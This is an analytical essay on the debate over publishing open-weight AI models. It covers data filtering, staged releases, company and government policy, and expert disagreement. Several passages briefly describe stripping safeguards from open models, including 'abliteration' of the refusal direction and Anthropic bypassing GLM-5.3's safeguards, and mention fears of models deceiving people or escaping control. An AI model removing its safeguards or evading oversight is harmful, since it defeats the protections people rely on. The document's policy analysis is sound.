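Nobody can tell what a safeguard has achieved without comparing the model to an otherwise identical one that lacks it. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers later improved some of its risky abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done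 without the filter. The study therefore compares protein models trained on data filtered to different degrees, to measure how much computing power it takes to recover what filtering removed.

Both groups could accept the design of such a test and still disagree about the attacker's budget. A capabilities researcher might consider $10,000 realistic for most criminals, while a safety researcher might insist on at least $1 million, plus a margin for future methods of attack. They would need to settle this before seeing the results.

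They may also disagree about what the safeguard should remove. Agreement looks easiest for biological weapons, because few people outside specialist laboratories need the most dangerous knowledge. It may be harder for hacking, because supporters of open release want small security teams to have capable models and may regard a model that cannot find software flaws as a failure. A developer could publish a version without this ability and give vetted defenders one with it, but some defenders want a model that nobody can withdraw. Some people may reject filtering altogether. *Position* (2026) warns that censors can use the same alignment methods to remove historical events or unwelcome opinions from a model.

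Passing the test would do little to reassure safety researchers who mainly fear that AI systems will escape human control. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as being abusive or willing to help with harmful requests. If they are right, there is little reason to expect filtering to prevent a model from deceiving people or pursuing its own aims.

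Even a safeguard that passes would protect the public only if attackers had no easier alternative. Moonshot's cuts left K3.1 Pro slightly worse at exploiting flaws than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which attackers could use instead. A developer that weakens its own model therefore takes on the full disadvantage, while the public gains little unless other developers do the same. Each developer might be willing to weaken its model if it expected the others to follow, which is the problem in the two-developer game. If proof of training became practical, each developer could use it to check that the others had left out the dangerous material.

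## What developers and governments have already moved toward

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version. It called the decision an experiment and hoped that AI researchers would begin to agree on when to withhold their work. Since then, developers have changed their policies several times and governments have begun to write rules. Concern about safety explains some of these changes, but commercial interests and rivalry between states explain many of the others.

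### GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue almost any opening sentence in plausible prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it for spam, fake news and abuse, and demonstrated a version fine-tuned to write endless positive or negative product reviews. OpenAI released the model's four sizes one at a time over nine months.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
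| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Other researchers disagreed about whether OpenAI needed to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine learning research, called it the "opposite of open" and said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared. Jeremy Howard, who teaches machine learning, took the danger more seriously and warned that automated text could drown out everything else online. An open letter in The Gradient, an AI magazine, asked OpenAI to publish the full model. It argued that Photoshop had done society little harm because everyone knows about it, and that publishing GPT-2 would likewise make readers more sceptical by making its abilities common knowledge.

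OpenAI knew that others could copy GPT-2 and hoped only to delay them. In August 2019, two computer scientists used about $50,000 worth of computing to replicate the largest version, and published their replica as OpenGPT-2.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". In tests, people had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility on average, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI's detector could identify about 95 per cent of the full model's output.

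Critics concluded that GPT-2 had been a false alarm, and Lambert still cites it as one. Supporters of staged release could answer that the delay gave researchers time to study the model and build detectors. The lack of misuse fits both accounts. OpenGPT-2, a replica, is better evidence for the critics because it had been public for more than two months without any known wave of abuse. But GPT-2 had about 1/1,900 as many parameters as Kimi K3 and could not write a working exploit, so it is a poor guide to the risks of models that can.

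### Why the leading models closed

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, which it released in 2020 through an API. Its one safety reason was that an API would let it respond to misuse. Its other two reasons were that selling access would pay for its research and that most people could not afford to run such a large model. In 2023 it also withheld GPT-4's size and training methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

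When business interests and safety concerns both favour secrecy, outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more. They can learn more from what OpenAI did when the two conflicted. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, after delaying it for more safety tests. OpenAI seems to have published the model because of competition, while concern about safety affected the timing. It kept its best models closed, which suited both its business and its safety policy.

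### Meta's change of policy

After its first LLaMA model leaked, Meta let almost anyone download its models and use them commercially, starting with Llama 2 in July 2023. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained this policy in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wanted to keep Meta from depending on a competitor's closed model the way it depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, he wrote, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue. He also argued that outside scrutiny would make open models safer.

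Meta has partly retreated from open weights. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In summer 2026, Meta offered a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, through an API. That August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2.

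Zuckerberg publicly cited safety as the reason for keeping Muse Spark 1.1 closed, but Meta's plan to publish version 1.2 suggests that commerce mattered too. If Meta had been worried mainly about dangerous abilities, it would have had little reason to publish a newer version. A delay of a few months is easier to explain commercially, since a company that offers its best model through an API loses some commercial advantage by giving the model away at once. Llama 4 had also disappointed many developers in April 2025, which weakened the case that openness would make Meta's models the industry standard.

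### The Chinese lead in open weights

As Meta pulled back, Chinese laboratories took over. Models from companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax dominate usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. The article reports the findings of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. In *Two Loops*, the commission's staff argue that widespread use of Chinese models could give China advantages that closed American models could not easily match, even if they scored better on tests.

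Chinese companies release open-weight models largely for commercial reasons. Foreign customers may hesitate to send their data to an unfamiliar Chinese company, but they can run a downloaded model themselves. Zixuan Li, Z.AI's director of product, said that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The Chinese government has encouraged this strategy. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing help the companies bear heavy losses.

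None of this commits the companies to publishing their future models. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. In July, Uren cited reports that the Chinese government was considering export controls on open-weight models. He thought the government would soon stop letting companies publish powerful models whose safeguards anyone could remove. If it imposes controls, outsiders may struggle to tell whether it wants to prevent misuse or keep the technology from rivals.

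### American policy

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It thought the evidence was insufficient to justify either restrictions or a promise never to impose them. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed indicators of risk, and restrict particular models if the evidence warranted it. The NTIA's advice was never binding, and it wrote the report under an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

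The government has since done some of the monitoring. CAISI's assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are the kind of evidence the NTIA wanted. But CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 more than two weeks after Z.AI published the weights, which was too late to inform a decision about that model. The assessment could still help officials decide about the next one.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than the NTIA by encouraging open models. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models and promised to help universities and start-ups get computing power. The main reason was rivalry with China. The plan argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, and that those standards should be American. It also asked CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks.

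In June 2026, two months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, Trump signed an order that addressed such risks more directly. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the government gains no power to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026).

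Officials exempted open models when they worked out the details of the White House's AI vetting plan. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, after a White House meeting with technology companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026) wrote in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the review would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. The companies most likely to be affected were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

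Exempting open models is backwards from a safety point of view, because nobody can withdraw one if a problem appears after launch. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a start-up group, the Little Tech Association, against restrictions on Chinese models. He agrees with them that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but thinks they went too far, because the government can reject a ban and still test open models. The exemption therefore looks like a commercial success for companies that publish open models or sell hardware for them, and it is not evidence that officials found those models safer.

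MacCarthy would ban any model that failed a compulsory review and enforce the ban through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. Critics reply that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. This objection is weaker for the largest models, because most people would have to rent the hardware to run them. But an attacker could rent hardware abroad, and MacCarthy accepts that such a ban would need international cooperation, particularly with China.

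### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act gives open models a limited exemption. Most developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators and provide information to companies that build on their models. A developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to do either, but must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

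The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the same figure Anthropic proposed in its June framework. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections, even if the licence is open. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model also doesn't qualify for the exemption if users above a certain size need a separate licence. Meta's Llama licence fails this test, and the newer Chinese licences with such terms would too.

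The computing threshold can miss capable models. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times its active parameters times the number of tokens it learns from. DeepSeek V3, on which R1 was built, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is only a third of the threshold, although R1 was close to the frontier when it came out. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but someone first has to notice that it is dangerous.

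These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can fine a developer or require it to withdraw a model from the European market, but neither measure would remove the copies of an open-weight model that people already have. Someone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its abilities or risk can become responsible for it under the Act, but a criminal is unlikely to report the change.

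China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. A company must meet them to run a chatbot there, but they are not a licensing system for publishing weights. For open models, a national standards committee known as TC260 provides guidance in its AI safety governance framework, most recently revised in September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that the committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks, and specify prohibited uses. These measures may help a careful company that downloads a model, but they won't stop an attacker who ignores the instructions.

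### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

American officials and lawmakers have considered several ways to limit the use of Chinese models. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

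Kimi K3's debut in July revived the idea. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of secretly distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". They were objecting to stolen technology rather than to attackers. Uren noted that Lambert and Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance.

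An Entity List designation does not appear to block American access to a company's technology, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes it as a way to do so. Z.AI was already on the list when Hugging Face downloaded GLM-5.2 to investigate its breach. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that banning the use of Chinese models could violate the US Constitution's free speech protections, because the models are freely available online. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security added that officials might worry about harming start-ups.

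Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese developer on the list over distillation. Zhou says the administration relies instead on technical defences against distillation, limits on government purchases, and support for American competitors.

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party endorsed a similar approach in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had spent seven months studying how American companies use Chinese models. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests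 and hosts. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and thought that replacing one of them could take six months.

The chairs compare these models to telephone network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison has limits. The developer cannot switch off a downloaded model, and the committees accept that running one on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. But a customer may still depend on the developer for the next version, and the chairs point out that companies can modify and rename a model until nobody knows where it came from.

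Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of the report's 12 recommendations. The government should:

- build an American open-weight AI initiative
- set a standard for where models come from
- create a "bill of materials" that shows which models a product contains
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
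- evaluate Chinese models systematically

The chairs also warn about hacking. They cite Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3 and say that someone could strip a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Unlike most of the autumn's reports, this one names the model's developer. But DeepSeek also serves its models through an API, so the attacker may not have needed the weights.

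Most of the recommendations Smalley lists would do little about hacking. Barring Chinese models from federal contracts would not affect a criminal in another country, and a strong American open-weight model could help the same criminal. These recommendations make more sense as a response to dependence on China. People who consider open weights dangerous and people who just want them to be American could both support restrictions on Chinese models but disagree about what American companies should publish.

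### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security covers misuse in more detail. Governments and companies agreed to it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published that day, lists six countries and ten companies and describes the declaration as still open to others. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It listed nine companies, without Japan's Sakana AI.

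In the clause on open weights, developers acknowledge the risk from the removal of safeguards, including by "abliteration", which erases a model's internal direction for refusal. They also acknowledge the importance of addressing that risk while preserving the benefits of open weights for research, innovation and safety. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the document alongside Hugging Face, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish or host open models. In few other documents have companies from both sides accepted the risk and the benefits in the same sentence.

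The commitments are weaker than the acknowledgement. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets them decide that it isn't appropriate. They promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and that it set no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Nor did Z.AI or Moonshot AI, so the declaration doesn't bind the companies whose open models worried people most that autumn.

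### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

Z.AI did help to write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which appeared the same month. Its eight contributors are Tse and four colleagues at Concordia AI, and three people at Z.AI. It covers only models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the frontier, and asks a developer to do the following before release:

1. Before training, filter dangerous material out of the data and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards.
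2. Test altered versions of the finished model. Testers should try fine-tuning, editing the weights, merging the model with others and further techniques, and outside auditors should have full access to the weights.
3. Compare the model with existing closed models and ordinary tools to estimate its marginal risk.
4. Assign the model to a green, yellow or red zone according to the risk that remains, including the risk from altered versions.
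5. Choose a form of release to suit the zone, and publish documentation with the weights.

A developer may publish a green model's weights in full. It should restrict a yellow model or release it in stages, for example by giving it to vetted researchers first or serving it through an API, and it should suspend the release of a red model. If an important part of the model or its training changes, the developer should test the affected parts again.

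Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for danger may need to be lower for an open model than for a closed one, because an open model reaches every kind of user at once, and one skilled team can strip its safeguards and share the result with everyone else. Their argument supports the main practical point of people who would withhold dangerous weights, and comes partly from a company that publishes some of the most capable open models.

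The framework leaves the hardest decisions to developers. Its thresholds depend on an overall judgment of four factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can cope, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues praise Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 but don't say which zone the model was in. Anthropic later got past the model's safeguards easily, which shows that a staged release can follow the recommended steps and still put a dangerous model in public hands.

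The framework also leaves out the added risk of losing control of AI systems, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk more than closed release does. Many safety researchers would object because, as Dickson said, some people who run a downloaded model will take few precautions.

Unlike the House report, the framework applies to models from any country, and most of its measures would take up Z.AI's time or lose it customers. That suggests a real concern about safety. Z.AI may also hope to reassure foreign customers and regulators, which would give it another reason to follow the rules. The framework is voluntary, and no other developer contributed to it.

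### What each side now accepts

These documents, together with the July industry letter and Amodei's reply to it, show where the public positions overlap. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that rules should focus on a model's capability and risk more than on whether it is open. Both sides could also agree with that, and they disagree mainly about what should follow.

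| Question | What leading figures on both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A general ban on open weights | Neither Amodei nor the letter's signers want one | Whether a government should be able to block a particular model |
| Chinese models | Amodei and the signers oppose stopping American businesses from using them | Whether to bar them from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, as the House chairs propose |
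| Testing before release | Developers should test capable models rigorously | Whether an open model must also pass after testers have retrained it, and whether restrictions should wait for demonstrated harm |
| Compulsory testing | The EU already requires it for the largest models, open or closed | Whether the US should require it too, as Amodei wants; its present review is voluntary and exempts open models |
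| Thresholds | Amodei, Zuckerberg, and Tse and colleagues all accept that a developer should hold back some models | Whether developers, national governments or an international body should set the thresholds |
| Removed safeguards | The companies that signed the Paris Call accept that this is a real risk | Who is responsible when someone uses an altered model to cause harm |

The middle column contains only public statements, and companies may ask for something different in private. Uren cites an Axios report in which a source close to the Trump administration said that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies lobby the administration to ban open-weight models. The claim comes from one anonymous source, and no laboratory has confirmed it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander asked who was leading the campaign against open weights and answered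 that nobody had admitted to it. But if capabilities researchers believe the Axios source, they have reason to doubt any closed laboratory that says it opposes a ban.

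## Why a shared understanding is hard to reach

By late 2026, people on both sides had explained their positions at length and answered each other in public. Some had signed the same declaration. The two sides still disagreed about how dangerous open-weight models are. Aumann proved in 1976 that people cannot keep disagreeing like this if certain conditions hold. Each condition that fails is a possible obstacle to a shared understanding.

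### Aumann's theorem and its conditions

Aumann proved that if two people start with the same beliefs and then learn different things, their current estimates of an event's probability must be equal if those estimates are strict common knowledge. This holds even if they don't show each other their evidence.

Aumann also showed how two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree, using the four states from the earlier example of Ann and Ben. Ann cannot tell *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*, and Ben can tell only whether the state is *d*. Suppose all four states are equally likely at first, and publishing the model would lead to a serious attack in *a* and *d* but not in *b* or *c*. The true state is again *a*. Ann thinks it is *a* or *b*, so she puts the chance of an attack at 1/2. Ben thinks it is *a*, *b* or *c*, so he puts it at 1/3.

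Ann and Ben can each work out the other's estimate. But the estimates are not common knowledge, because Ben cannot rule out *c*, and in *c* Ann would not know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1. If they take turns announcing their estimates, they soon agree.

| Announcement | States still possible for anyone listening |
|---|---|
| Ann: 1/2 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* (she would say this in any state) |
| Ben: 1/3 | *a*, *b*, *c* (in *d* he would have said 1) |
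| Ann: 1/2 | *a*, *b* (in *c* she would now have said 0) |
| Ben: 1/2 | *a*, *b* |

Ann's second announcement changes Ben's mind even though she repeats the same number. If the state were *c*, she would have ruled out *d* after hearing Ben's 1/3, and her number would have changed because she would have known that the state was *c*, where there is no attack.

The general proof relies on averaging. Once both estimates are common knowledge, the states still possible divide into groups, and Ann cannot tell apart the states within a group. Her estimate is the same in every group, so it must equal the average across groups, which is the event's probability across all those states. The same is true of Ben's estimate. If they started with the same beliefs, they assign the same overall probability, so their estimates are equal.

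Ann and Ben must start with the same beliefs, reason correctly from what they learn, and estimate the probability of the same event. They must also have common knowledge of each other's estimates, which they cannot get from announcements they don't trust. Researchers who argue about open weights often don't meet these conditions.

### Different expectations of AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. They were about a tenth of those contacted. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

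| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers expected more from current methods than the academics and engineers did. Field describes one outlook that treats AI as a controllable tool and another that treats it as an agent that may escape control. People who see AI as a tool will mainly ask who might misuse a published model, while those who see it as an agent will also worry about what the model might do by itself, so they can estimate the danger differently from the same test result. The averages for safety researchers are only a rough guide because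 they come from at most ten people, most of whom Field reached through a single fellowship programme.

Aumann's condition concerns what people believed before they saw any evidence, which a survey can't measure. The two outlooks might differ only because people have read different things, and Field leans towards this explanation. Of the respondents, 63 per cent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as preserving themselves. People who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers (0.23²). People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety.

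Field tested whether reading arguments about risk changes people's minds by randomly giving each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings about powerful technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to establish an effect. Only 87 respondents reached this stage, and five minutes' reading is a weak test. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

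Sceptics may have heard the arguments and not counted them as evidence. One respondent said of a passage, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Field cites the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which involves reasoning about very advanced systems that nobody has built. In 2022, Vael Gates found a similar divide in interviews with around 100 AI researchers, who, by Field's account, preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing. The safety researchers in Field's survey, for their part, knew somewhat less about standard machine learning concepts.

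Expectations can change quickly when the evidence is vivid. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. On average, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060.

### The same word for different things

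Two people who argue about whether open models are "safe" may have different events in mind. Even careful survey questions can have this problem. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The questions sound nearly equivalent, but the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

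Their questions about extinction produced inconsistent answers. When they asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked a different group how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10 per cent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The probability of "doom" that researchers often quote to each other is even vaguer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, permanent loss of human power and the collapse of civilisation among its meanings, and adds that there is no standard way to estimate it.

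Two surveys of machine learning researchers defined "safety research" differently. In 2016, 47 per cent of respondents wanted it to have a higher priority. In 2019, 68 per cent of 524 respondents did, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The earlier survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. The later one included making systems more robust and trustworthy, which many capabilities researchers would say they already do. Zhang and colleagues warn that the new definition may explain the rise.

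People can likewise support "openness" without supporting the publication of weights. In the same 2019 survey, 84 per cent said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants, by contrast, wanted openness at every layer of an AI system. To them, a model with public weights and secret training data might not count as open.

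Lambert's use of "fine" caused a similar confusion. He expected a leaked Mythos to cause a rise in incidents. Someone who would call that rise a disaster could accept his whole forecast and still think they disagreed with him.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

In Aumann's example, Ben changes his estimate because he trusts Ann's, even though he never sees her evidence. People who trust each other can agree even when some of the evidence is secret, but much of the secret evidence about open-weight models belongs to companies that profit from one conclusion or the other.

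OpenAI kept the retrained models and the details of its methods private after its worst-case test of gpt-oss, so safety researchers had to rely partly on the company's word that the model was safe enough to publish. If the test had shown serious danger, capabilities researchers would have had to rely partly on the company's word that the danger was real.

Anthropic, which issued a warning about GLM-5.3, competes with the model's developer. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a public fight with "substantial commercial interests at stake". It names Amodei on one side and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, on the other.

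A reader who suspects that a warning has a commercial motive can reasonably learn less from it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is dangerous (the numbers here are invented). An independent laboratory would publish a warning 80 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it were harmless, so its warning should raise the reader's estimate to 89 per cent (0.8/0.9). If a competitor would also warn 80 per cent of the time about a dangerous model, but 60 per cent of the time about a harmless one, its warning should raise the estimate only to 57 per cent (0.8/1.4). The same arithmetic applies to reassurance from a company that sells chips to people who run open models. Two readers who distrust different companies can therefore disagree more after seeing the same announcements.

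Independent tests such as Irregular's and the Japanese institute's reduce this problem for hacking, because outsiders can download GLM-5.3 and check the results. The problem is harder to solve for biological weapons, because the most convincing details are also the most dangerous to share.

Researchers' interests and values may also affect what evidence they produce. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the field may produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms, citing a study which found that the values expressed in prominent machine learning papers were overwhelmingly about how well systems perform. Safety researchers, whose job is to look for dangers, may have the opposite bias.

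### False alarms and early ones

In October 2026, Lambert and Dean Ball discussed online what Lambert called the "boy who cried wolf" story about the leading AI laboratories. Capabilities researchers who tell this story point to the alarms over GPT-2 and GPT-4. Many safety researchers remember the same alarms as early warnings about a technology that was becoming dangerous.

Both groups can respond reasonably to this history and end up with very different opinions of the next warning. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that the people who issue warnings are good or poor judges of danger. Good judges would warn about a harmless model 20 per cent of the time, and poor judges 80 per cent. After two warnings about models that turned out to be harmless, the odds that they are good judges fall from 1:1 to 1:16, a probability of about 6 per cent. A second researcher, who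 took the warnings to be about later models, doesn't count them as mistakes and stays at 50 per cent. These percentages are invented to illustrate how two people could react so differently to the announcement of Mythos in April.

A warning that names the model, the harm and a date leaves less room for disagreement about whether it came true. It also makes it easier to show that the person who gave it was wrong, which may be why so few people give such specific warnings. Past false alarms are a poor reason to ignore warnings altogether, since a later one may prove correct.

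### What people said and what others heard

In July 2026, both sides ran into the gap Lambert later described between what people say and what others hear. Nvidia's industry letter opposed premature restrictions, but *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (Davison, 2026) described it as a call for all AI to be open-weight, a far more radical demand. Willison read the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or new limits by the government, which is closer to the text.

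In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied in bold type that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. Some of his critics may have understood him better than his denial suggests, since a researcher who expects most powerful open models to fail the compulsory tests he proposes could see those tests as effectively a ban.

Because of such misreadings, even someone who understood Nvidia's letter correctly can't assume that others did. The letter therefore creates less common knowledge than one would expect from its publicity.

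The most extreme statements may also spread most widely. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who called open-sourcing "just sheer catastrophe". Casper and colleagues, who work on the dangers of open weights, believe that a good future will include both open-weight and proprietary models. They want better safeguards partly so that a backlash doesn't deprive the public of the benefits of open models. A capabilities researcher who has heard only Yudkowsky would not expect people who work on these dangers to hold such views.

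Even survey results can leave opposite impressions, because each side can quote the figure that suits it. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, while 10.6 per cent named malicious use. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues criticise Grace and colleagues for asking researchers to predict extinction at all. But the findings are compatible, because someone can put a 10 per cent chance on extinction and still worry more about malicious use.

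### What each group thinks the other believes

Common knowledge depends on people's beliefs about each other, which researchers have rarely measured. The closest attempt is a survey from May and June 2022, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). Its 327 respondents were researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They gave their own opinion of each statement and then predicted how many of their colleagues would agree.

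| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| It is unethical to build and release a system that people can easily misuse | 59% | 57% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other sciences | 82% | 53% |

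On average, respondents were almost exactly right about the first statement, the one most relevant to open weights. They greatly overestimated support for scaling, possibly because its supporters were prominent in public debate. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points.

Grace and colleagues asked 671 of their respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question did not specify whose concerns, and many respondents may have been thinking of the general public. Anyone who believes safety researchers' concerns come largely from such misunderstanding has little reason to study their arguments.

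Few surveys have asked about open weights. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey in which 51 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society gave their views on 50 proposed safety practices. Most agreed with "no unsafe open-sourcing", but 13.7 per cent disagreed, one of the highest shares for any practice. The word "unsafe" makes the agreement hard to interpret, because someone could support the practice and think that no existing model is unsafe to open-source. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* mentions a 2025 poll on the website YouCongress, in which AI experts were split over banning future open models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction.

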